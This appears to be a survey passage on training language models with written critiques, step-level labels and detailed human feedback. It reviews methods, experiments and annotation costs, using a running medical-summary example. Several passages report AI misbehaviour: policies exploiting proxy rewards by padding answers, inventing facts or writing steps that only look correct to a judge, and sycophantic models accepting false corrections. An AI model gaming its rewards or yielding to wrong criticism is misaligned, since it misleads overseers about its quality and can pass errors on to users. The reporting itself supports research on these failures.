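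For the medical summary, the training example would pair the doctor's notes with a revision that says "Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days". The example includes the dose that the critique asked for, but not the critique. It reflects the comment "The rest is fine" only if the model left the rest unchanged while revising. The example also doesn't mark which words the doctor cared about, so the model gets as much practice at writing "You have a chest infection" as at including the dose.

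Scheurer and colleagues' method also does not learn from failed revisions. Song and colleagues treat this method as a special case of a broader family of methods, and in their tests it did worse than versions that learned from failed revisions too.

Another improvement is to train on revisions only when the model's original attempts have all failed. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GOLF. The model sees all its failed attempts at a request, together with their critiques, and writes new answers based on the whole collection. One failed summary may have a clear layout and another the right warning about side effects, and a revision can combine them. If none of the original attempts earned a reward, the algorithm replaces one of them with a successful revision. In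 a group of four, the revision then has a reward 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it, so the model can learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

Qwen3-235B, a large language model, wrote the critiques and gave the rewards. On tests of conversation and creative writing, GOLF raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 54.0 to 69.3. An earlier method that revised each answer from its own critique reached 67.0. GOLF's lead over that method was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 50.2 to 40.9, but nearly half of that lead came from a single measure. The paper's table implies that GOLF beat a baseline without revisions by 61% on this measure, while its text gives 12.7%.

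### Collecting critiques from people

Most recent experiments use critiques from models because human critiques are slow and expensive to collect. For *HelpSteer3*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries to write critiques of answers from a range of models.

Each critique had to be 2 to 10 sentences long and begin with an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The doctor's remark might become "The response is mostly helpful", followed by an explanation of what was missing. Annotators compared two answers to the same request before finalising either critique, which made them less likely to be harsh about small faults. Those who judged code or science needed relevant qualifications or experience. They could check facts online but were not allowed to use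 language models.

Three to five annotators worked on each task. Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed best, and dropped the answer if even those differed too much. That left 81,642 answers with critiques averaging 438 characters. In early samples, they had found that annotators who disagreed with everyone else tended to be mistaken. But the filter treats a careless annotator and the only careful one the same way. If four people call a medical summary "perfectly helpful" and a fifth calls it "slightly helpful" because the dose is missing, the filter discards the fifth critique.

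Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the answers according to the critiques. At first many ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues had such tasks redone and kept some of the rejected edits as examples of what not to do.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to edit text in response to them. After learning to imitate human edits, the second model returned the text unchanged about 30% of the time. They think this is because people keep most of the original words when they edit, so a model that copies everything predicts most of the edited text correctly. Reinforcement learning with the bad edits as counterexamples fixed the problem.

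The two models then improved answers to about 22,000 requests, and other models trained on the results. At this stage, models wrote the critiques, although they had learned to do so from people. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of this gain may come from copying better drafts, because the drafts came from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which scores 85.0 by itself. When Nemotron trained on improved versions of its own drafts, its score rose by only 3.4 points, to 88.4.

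### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues' method leaves the critique in its original words and doesn't need a revision. They put the critique in front of the request and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it. If x is the request, o the answer and c the critique, training maximises the average of

log π(o | x, c)

The model thus learns to follow "You left out the dose; the rest is fine" with an otherwise good summary that leaves out the dose. To get a better summary, the user writes praise in place of the critique, such as "Accurate and clear, with the full dose".

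Bayes' rule explains why this could work. A perfectly trained model would give each answer the probability

π(o | x, c) = π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o) / Z

Here π₀ is the original model, P(c | x, o) is the probability that the critic would respond to this answer with c, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model includes the dose 10% of the time. The critic praises 80% of the summaries with a dose and, through inattention, 10% of those without. The products are 0.08 with a dose and 0.09 without, so a model conditioned on praise includes the dose 47% of the time. A more careful critic would raise this percentage.

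The model may never have seen fully positive critiques of this kind of summary. Luo and colleagues hope that it will combine what it has learned from mixed critiques, much as an image generator can draw a surfing banana without having seen one. "The rest is fine" from this critique and "the dose is right, but the wording is confusing" from another would then both contribute to a good summary.

A second stage tests whether the answers the model writes when its prompt includes praise earn the critic's praise. The critic comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer together with the new comment. If a summary still omits the dose, for example, the model trains on it with a complaint instead of praise.

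GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the critiques. After the first stage, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose only from 27.0% to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% from training on correct answers. The second stage raised it to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. The first stage requires knowing which answers are correct, because Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, although they describe the method as free of verifiers and filtering.

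Researchers also have to choose the praise carefully. When it included remarks about conciseness, short answers received more of that praise, so training made answers even shorter and learning became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to filter out remarks about length.

### Teaching the model to do without the critique

The fourth way is self-distillation, which relies on the fact that a model usually answers better with a critique in its prompt. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes the critique. Training makes the student answer more like the teacher.

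Song and colleagues' version stays close to revise-and-imitate training. The model writes an answer y₀ to the request x, receives the critique and writes a revision y₁. Training then moves the weights in the direction

(R(y₁) − b) × ∇log π(y₁ | x)

where R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The critique is missing from π(y₁ | x), so the model has to make the revision likely without it. A revision that scores below b becomes less likely.

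The choice of baseline b matters because critiques can make nearly all revisions correct. If each revision has a 95% chance of being right, all eight in a group will be right about 66% of the time. In those groups, GRPO would give every revision an advantage of zero because it compares them with one another. If only a quarter of the first attempts were right, using their average reward as b would give each correct revision an advantage of 0.75.

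In principle, the algorithm should also correct for the critique's influence on the revision by multiplying the update by π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, critique). But if each of 200 words is 5% less likely without the critique, this ratio is about 0.00004. Such extreme values made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted some bias.

They also tested a method that adds a loss, −log π(c | x, y₀), to ordinary reinforcement learning, training the model to predict the critique itself. The model learns from the doctor's whole sentence, so it learns to write "You left out the dose" after a summary without one. In the tests, Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on them. The table shows how the model did on its first attempt, with no critique available.

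| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path in a graph | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories, scored 1–10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Training the model to answer, read the critique and answer again did little to improve its first attempts at these tasks. On the logic puzzles it reached 35.2%, slightly below GRPO without critiques. The model learned to use critiques, but it still needed them to answer well.

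Predicting critiques seems to work only when added to other training. When Luo and colleagues trained on a similar task alone, using GPT-5-nano's rather general critiques, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques helps by giving the network information about its failures that rare rewards can't provide, but their mathematical analysis covers only an idealised early stage of training.

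Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained models with revisions on tasks without a single right answer, such as playing a character or a student who makes mistakes. A language model judged each attempt and wrote the critique. Drafts and revisions went into the same GRPO group, so a revision was reinforced only if it scored better than the others. Qwen3-8B's average score over ten tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.68 with GRPO alone and to 0.73 with revisions. The critiques helped most in some of the social tasks, but GRPO alone was slightly better at imitating literary characters and students who make mistakes.

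### Rescoring the original answer

Self-distillation doesn't require a revision. In SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep the original answer and have the teacher calculate how likely each of its words would have been after reading the feedback f. The loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher at every position t:

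L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

The dot stands for all possible next words, and y₍<t₎ is the answer so far. The algorithm holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. The update is equivalent to giving each possible next word an advantage of log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

In the medical summary, the fault lies after "Take". The probabilities might be

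| Next word | Student | Teacher, after the critique | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amoxicillin", as in the summary | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| "500" | 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.95 |
| "seven", later in the summary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The critique "You left out the dose" produces a strong training signal at one position, where the student can learn to write "500" even though it didn't in this attempt. Ideally, "the rest is fine" produces zero signal at every other position.

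Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming problems, where the feedback came from error messages and failed tests rather than human critics. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Imitating the teacher's successful revisions reached 42.7% and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

But the teacher's prompt often contained more than error messages. If the student had solved the same problem in another attempt, the prompt included that solution too. In a shorter comparison, error messages alone gave 39.9%, the student's own solutions alone 42.6%, and both together 48.3%. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

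SDPO can use critiques instead of error messages. *MulFeRL* (2026), for example, tests SDPO with critiques from GPT-4o. When SDPO uses critiques, their wording matters, including the words "the rest is fine".

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied how different kinds of critique of mathematical solutions affect the teacher. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the teacher gave slightly negative advantages to words throughout the correct step. Its prompt marked the step as correct but no longer contained the student's wording, so the teacher favoured other phrasings. Similarly, if a doctor reviewing a model's answer writes "the rest is fine", training could make the model less likely to repeat the wording the doctor approved.

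Showing the teacher a complete correct solution had the same effect on a larger scale, because another person's solution uses different notation and takes different steps. To fix this, Kara and Ersoy had the critic copy the correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step, and continue from there. This turns the critique into a correction. The doctor would write, "You have a chest infection. Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days and finish the course."

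The critic has to leave out the faulty step because the teacher tends to copy what is in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that when the prompt included the student's failed program, the teacher's new programs produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out.

The student, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 35.8% of attempts correctly after training on the aligned critiques from a much larger critic, QwQ-32B, compared with 30.6% after training on complete solutions and 19.7% after GRPO. The critic had also seen the correct solution, so the comparison shows the value of presenting it in the student's own words. The test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the lead over complete solutions was 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its score on these same problems, so the figures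 are probably too high.

### Learning from users' replies

People did write the feedback in one of these experiments. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 14,000 real chatbot conversations, using the user's next message as feedback on each response. If a user asks for "YES or NO", gets a full sentence and complains, the teacher is given the complaint and assigns a lower probability to the superfluous words.

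The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult mathematics and coding requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the users were not commenting on the mistakes of the models being trained. Many follow-up messages also aren't critiques, though Kleine Buening and colleagues show examples in which an irrelevant message hardly affects the advantages. They also tested adaptation to individual users, but those users were simulated.

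### When the critique is wrong

A model that has learned to accept criticism may also accept wrong criticism. Suppose a model's summary correctly gives a dose as 500 mg, and a doctor, thinking of another patient, replies that it should be 50. With this reply in its prompt, the model may well change the dose. If the model is then trained to give the changed answer without seeing the reply, the mistake can reach patients this doctor has never seen.

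Language models gave in to unfounded objections before most of these methods existed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants factual questions and then challenged their answers. The assistants often apologised for mistakes they hadn't made. The experiment doesn't show whether training on written critiques makes this worse.

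The way researchers build their training data suggests that models could learn to accept critiques that are wrong. Wang and colleagues wanted their editing model to apply every piece of feedback, so they removed critiques that the human editors hadn't acted on and treated edits based on the editor's own judgement as bad examples. As a result, the model never saw anyone rightly reject a critique. Song and colleagues usually end the exchange once an answer is right, and Huang and colleagues' revisions start only from failed attempts, so their models get almost no practice at defending a correct answer.

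Luo and colleagues' results show how strongly a critique can affect a model trained in this way. With praise in its prompt, their model solved 68.5% of the MATH500 problems. With a critique that called the answer incoherent and incomplete, it solved 17.1%, far below the original model's 63.8%. A conventionally trained version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% with either prompt. In training, harsh critiques had come before poor answers, so the model had learned to produce poor answers after them. The result shows that a critique can override the model's knowledge, though this is different from accepting a false correction.

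The risk also exists in theory when models learn from users' replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their training maximises the hidden reward of the user who wrote the reply, so if that user wrongly prefers 50 mg, the model will learn to prefer it too.

The most common remedy is to check revisions against an independent reward. GOLF adds only successful revisions to training. In Song and colleagues' method, a revision that wrongly gives 50 mg would get a reward of 0. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, its advantage would be −0.25, so training would make the mistake less likely.

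SDPO has no such check, but Hübotter and colleagues also tested a mixture with GRPO:

A = λ × A_GRPO + (1 − λ) × A_SDPO

Suppose the student gave "500" a probability of 0.9, and the wrong critique lowers the teacher's probability to 0.05. The SDPO advantage is −2.89. If the summary's reward is 0.75 above the group average, an equal mixture gives about −1.07, so training still wrongly makes "500" less likely. With λ = 0.9, the result is about +0.39, and "500" becomes more likely. Hübotter and colleagues used λ = 0.9 to help models too weak to interpret feedback well. It helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. The feedback in that experiment came from running the code, so it didn't test the mixture with mistaken critiques.

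Engineers could also include false critiques of correct answers in training and reward the model for keeping those answers. This and the other checks need a reward that doesn't depend on the critique. A mathematics problem or a program can provide one, but for a medical summary someone has to compare the dose with the notes. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. A similar problem arises when the critic also assigns the rewards. Qwen3-235B had both roles in GOLF's conversation and writing tests, so if it misidentified the correct dose as 50 mg, its critique would recommend that dose and its reward would reinforce the error.

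## Whether more detailed feedback teaches more

A doctor who writes "You left out the dose; the rest is fine" gives a language model more to learn from than a thumbs down, but also spends more time on it and has more chances to be wrong. Metz and colleagues argue that comparing two outputs, the usual feedback for language models, is a very limited way to communicate, and that systems should accept richer feedback. The richer feedback is worth collecting only if

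- it carries more information about the fault
- people can supply it reliably
- the learner can use it
- the improvement repays the extra time

### How much ten marks can tell

Suppose an annotator judges a ten-sentence answer, either with one verdict on the whole answer or with a mark of good or bad on each sentence. If good and bad are equally common, and each mark has a probability C of being right, a mark carries

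1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C)

bits of information. This is 1 bit for an annotator who is always right and 0 for one who guesses.

| Feedback | Each mark is right | Bits per mark | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ten sentence marks | 70% | 0.119 | 1.19 |
| Ten sentence marks | 60% | 0.029 | 0.29 |

Ten fairly unreliable marks can carry more than twice as much information as one reliable verdict. But the information in a mark is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between its accuracy and 50%, so a drop in accuracy from 70% to 60% removes about three quarters of it. The ten marks together carry as much information as the verdict when each mark is right about 64% of the time.

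The totals for ten marks are an upper bound, because they assume independent marks that split evenly between good and bad. An annotator who misunderstands the question may get all ten wrong. If 98% of sentences are good, even perfect marks carry only 0.14 bits each, because the learner could have guessed most of them.

A bit of feedback about one sentence also differs in value from a bit about the whole answer. An annotator who marks sentences one by one could approve them all as true, even if the answer addresses the wrong question or leaves out a necessary dose.

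### Whether people agree on the details

Measuring C requires knowing the correct judgements, so researchers usually measure how often annotators agree instead. If two annotators are each right with probability C and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². At the break-even point this is only about 54%, compared with 50% for two people who guess.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found much better agreement than that. They had two crowd workers mark the errors in each of 300 answers that a language model gave to factual questions. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But when the researchers split the sentences at commas and semicolons, the workers agreed for 83% of the pieces on whether the piece contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.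 If the workers' mistakes were independent, this corresponds to a C of about 91%, and the marks for this kind of error did split almost evenly.

The workers also agreed on whether a sentence contained factual errors 92% of the time, but this figure is weaker evidence of real agreement if such errors are rare. Two people who each flagged one sentence in twenty at random would agree on 90.5% of all sentences. Many studies therefore report kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

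CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked or disliked in two long answers, give reasons, and choose the better answer. Agreement on the better answer had a kappa of 0.47, but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because they didn't have to mark every fault and might have accepted one another's marks. The researchers didn't ask them whether they would have. Judah and colleagues made a similar allowance for actions their critics left unmarked.

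Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on whether the answer warned of risks was low in both cases, probably because a missing warning is hard to notice.

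The rise in agreement on correctness may overstate the improvement. The researchers used a version of kappa that treats every rating as equally likely by chance, so it is high whenever nearly all the ratings are the same, and average correctness in the sentence-level ratings was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. However, marking sentences may have removed a bias against shorter answers. The doctors' answers were shorter than the models', and physicians rated their correctness at only 0.78 when judging whole answers but 0.99 when judging sentences.

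Annotators can agree more when they judge smaller pieces of text, but less when they choose among finer categories. *LongEval* (2023) reports that when people rated how faithful long summaries were to their sources, their scores had a standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100 with fine-grained annotation and 14.0 with coarse annotation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.70 when researchers sorted users' replies to chatbots into two categories, and 0.60 when they used a more detailed set. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) reports kappas below 0.5 in existing datasets with detailed human labels for summaries. It also found that training on a language model's detailed feedback worked better than training on human feedback, which it attributes to having more data of similar quality.

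### Rewards for individual sentences

Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiments show how training can use the location of a fault. In the simpler experiment, GPT-2 learned to write less toxic text. The rewards came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer trained on human judgements, and no people judged the model's output. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text with the sentence included.

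Suppose the toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and still 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which identify the second sentence as the main problem. The single reward is 0.4, given after the third sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward minus a constant, so the same texts score highest under both. Apart from discounting, the sentence rewards have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to leave the best policy unchanged.

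Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text and reduced toxicity faster during training. Both versions reward the same outcome, so the difference probably comes from where in the text the rewards are given.

The other experiment used the workers' marks on answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, one for irrelevant or repetitive pieces, one for sentences with factual errors, and one for whole answers that leave out information. The first two give +1 for no error and −1 for an error, and the algorithm multiplies their scores by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. A relevant but false sentence without commas therefore gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 as soon as the model finishes it.

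Wu and colleagues compared training on detailed rewards with training on the same workers' preferences between whole answers. On 200 test questions, people found fewer factual errors in the answers from detailed rewards. They judged these answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred the answers from detailed rewards in 30.5% of cases and those from preference training in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. That is 61 answers to 49, and if neither method were better, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that detailed rewards reduced particular errors, but little evidence that people liked the answers more.

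Specific judgements were also easier for a proxy to learn. The model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the preference model correctly predicted which was better overall only 57.2% of the time. But a specific reward can be exploited if nothing balances it. Without the reward for relevance, answers became about 76% longer, as the policy copied a lot of text from its sources. Without the reward for factual accuracy, the policy answered more directly and invented facts.

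CH-Wang and colleagues found a clearer overall improvement in 2025 with a different method. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its own answers, fixing the passages annotators disliked one at a time, and was then trained on preferences for the rewritten versions. Four people compared the resulting models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Preferences used for training | Elo score |
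|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Human choice between two answers | 1465 |
| First disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| All disliked passages rewritten | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 169 points means winning about 73% of comparisons. This lead is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. Training on every step instead of only the complete rewrite made no significant difference. The researchers didn't test rewrites made without the annotators' marks, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting itself.

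Detailed feedback required a suitable training method. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on pairs that differed by a single edit, the model's output could degenerate completely. DPO can widen the gap in probability between the two versions while making both less likely. A variant of DPO designed for very similar pairs avoided this.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a case where more detailed feedback made a proxy reward model worse. People rated about 5,000 generated images from 1 to 4. One proxy learned to predict these ratings directly. Others first predicted attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, then combined them into a rating. The direct proxy predicted new human ratings better, even before the researchers counted the cost of collecting the attributes.

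The attribute labels came from other models, not from people, so this experiment doesn't show that detailed human feedback is harmful. The detailed proxies also had to rate images using a weighted sum of a few chosen attributes, so they couldn't represent any other reason someone might like an image. In a controlled test where Collins and colleagues knew which attributes mattered, the detailed labels did help.

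### Labels for steps of reasoning

A mathematical solution is a good test of detailed feedback because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a language model. For most solutions, the labellers stopped at the first mistake. When they did this, the labels on a correct solution gave the same information as a single verdict on the whole solution. The labels on a wrong ten-step solution also showed where it first went wrong, which is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of extra information.

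The researchers trained a proxy reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give about 0.09, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

For each of 500 test problems, the proxy then picked the solution it rated highest out of many, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, 72.9% were correct, compared with 63.8% for a proxy trained only on whether final answers were correct. But the two proxies were trained on different sets of solutions, and the step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that the current proxy had rated highly.

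For a fair comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller proxies on identical solutions, with their large proxy in place of the human labellers. Step labels gave better results than verdicts on whole solutions at every amount of data. This shows that the detail was useful when a fairly accurate model supplied it, but not that people would do as well. Lightman and colleagues also never retrained the policy that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found similar final accuracy with both kinds of feedback on primary school mathematics, though step labels needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results to the amount of feedback.

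Later work both supports and qualifies their findings. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares their human labels with labels from a language model and with Monte Carlo estimates. Monte Carlo estimates need no judge, because a model completes the solution several times from a given step and the step's score depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. The human labels used the least data and produced the best proxy for finding errors, but the worst for choosing among eight solutions. This may be because a choice counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Human labels penalise that mistake, while Monte Carlo estimates directly measure the chance of a right final answer.

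Human labels are expensive, so researchers have automated them. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central challenge for this kind of proxy is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) presents a faster Monte Carlo method, which tests the middle of a wrong solution and then searches only the half that contains the first error. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of the 128 needed to test every step. But Monte Carlo labels are noisy, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, partly because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

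In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labels the steps of a system that searches for information and answers questions. The researchers labelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of the labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a policy can still exploit a learned judge of steps, and recommends fixed checks by a program where possible. A policy can learn to write steps that only look correct to the judge, so finer rewards don't remove the risk of over-optimisation.

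### Written critiques compared with scores

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written critiques make a proxy reward model harder to exploit. They were interested in work that experts can judge well, but only in small amounts. Instead of human experts, they used a stronger language model, which wrote a critique of each output and scored it out of 100.

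In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both settings, the proxy reward model was based on the model being trained, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

The training loop has four steps:

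1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when the policy over-optimises, so that the expert's scores fall while the proxy's scores rise.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Update the proxy with these critiques and continue training.

Training directly on the expert's scores, with up to around 100,000 graded outputs, raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton count these gains as 100% and express the other results as a share of them. The table also shows the reduction in expert-graded outputs compared with direct training.

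| Proxy reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with a rubric | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the prompting experiments, the expert model wrote rubrics for the proxy from ten graded outputs at a time. The researchers generated several rubrics, compared the resulting scores with the expert's on at least 800 outputs, and combined the best three. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Updating the rubric after the first round helped little, and for research plans the rubrics were no better than the original grading prompt. Putting complete graded examples in the prompt mostly didn't work, although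 it reached about 35% for stories when each topic had its own examples.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's entire assessment, including its reasoning and score. It was robust enough that Ye and Benton updated it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation. For stories, 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 per update recovered about 80% of the gain, while 20,000 at the start and 10,000 per update recovered all of it. Initial fine-tuning on too few critiques made the proxy agree less with the expert.

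Collecting critiques of new outputs also mattered. When the researchers restarted the policy from scratch, proxies from the second and third rounds led to the full improvement. The proxy from the first round didn't, because it was trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories, and its scores became less reliable as the policy's writing changed.

Ye and Benton then trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest set of critiques. Each update realigned the proxy's scores with the expert's, but the policy over-optimised against the proxy within 200 training steps every time. The proxy trained on full critiques recovered the whole gain with 800 steps between updates.

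The scores, however, added no measurable benefit to the critiques. In a method similar to self-distillation, the proxy received the expert's critique, generated its own assessment, and was then trained to produce that assessment without the critique. It recovered about 80% of the gain whether or not the critique came with the expert's score.

These results favour written critiques, but the proxy trained on scores produced a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment before giving a score. Some of their robustness may come from this reasoning rather than the expert's words. Ye and Benton compared critiques with bare scores only for stories, and they ran each method only once or twice. The expert model, Claude, also graded the final results, so "100%" means that Claude rated the policy's outputs as highly as those of a directly trained policy, and human readers might not agree.

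### What the detail costs

Estimates of how much longer detailed feedback takes vary because researchers compare it with different tasks. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also highlighted passages and gave reasons. They had to read both long answers carefully in either case. Wu and colleagues' workers spent about six minutes per question whether they compared answers or marked errors, but they compared four answers in that time and marked the errors in just one.

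Detailed feedback takes longer than a quick rating of the same answer. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate up to six of its sentences. By the earlier calculation, six sentence ratings would each have to be right about 74% of the time to carry as much information per second as one whole-answer rating that is right 90% of the time.

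Annotators can save time by marking only part of an output. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with ratings based on six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. This works for estimating how good an answer is, but it may leave the faulty sentence unmarked, which is a problem when the feedback has to show a learner where the fault lies. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a similar compromise for reasoning, in which an expert labels every k-th step. With k = 5, the expert labels a fifth of the steps, but an error may lie anywhere in a stretch of five.

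Choosing what to show annotators can also help. In Lightman and colleagues' simulations, labelling required about 2.6 times less data when most of the solutions were wrong but convincing than when they were chosen at random. Ye and Benton found no such benefit from choosing stories on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert.

Writing a critique takes longer than giving a score, so reducing the number of outputs saves proportionally less time. Suppose a person needs two minutes to read and score a story, and ten minutes if they also write a critique. Using one-twentieth as many stories would then cut the total time to a quarter. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 critiques in Ye and Benton's smallest starting set for stories would still take 500 hours.

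## Inconsistent critics and critics who disagree

Few experts can spare 500 hours to write critiques, so engineers usually divide the work among several people, whose judgements conflict. Suppose two doctors score a summary written for patients, and one gives it 8 out of 10 while the other gives it 4. One of them may have misread it, or become stricter since last week. One may have no settled view and be reacting to whatever stands out. Or the two doctors may want different things from a summary. The best way to handle the disagreement depends on its cause, but the training data contain the same two scores in each case.

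### Telling four kinds of conflict apart

A slip happens when the same person, with the same standard, answers differently when asked again. To find slips, a researcher shows annotators some outputs twice, with enough other work in between that they forget their first answer. If slips are independent, C can be calculated from a person's agreement with themselves in the same way as from agreement between two annotators, so someone who repeats 82% of their own good-or-bad marks has a C of about 0.9. But this method only catches random errors. It misses the mistake of a doctor who always confuses the same two drugs, because the doctor gives the same wrong answer both times.

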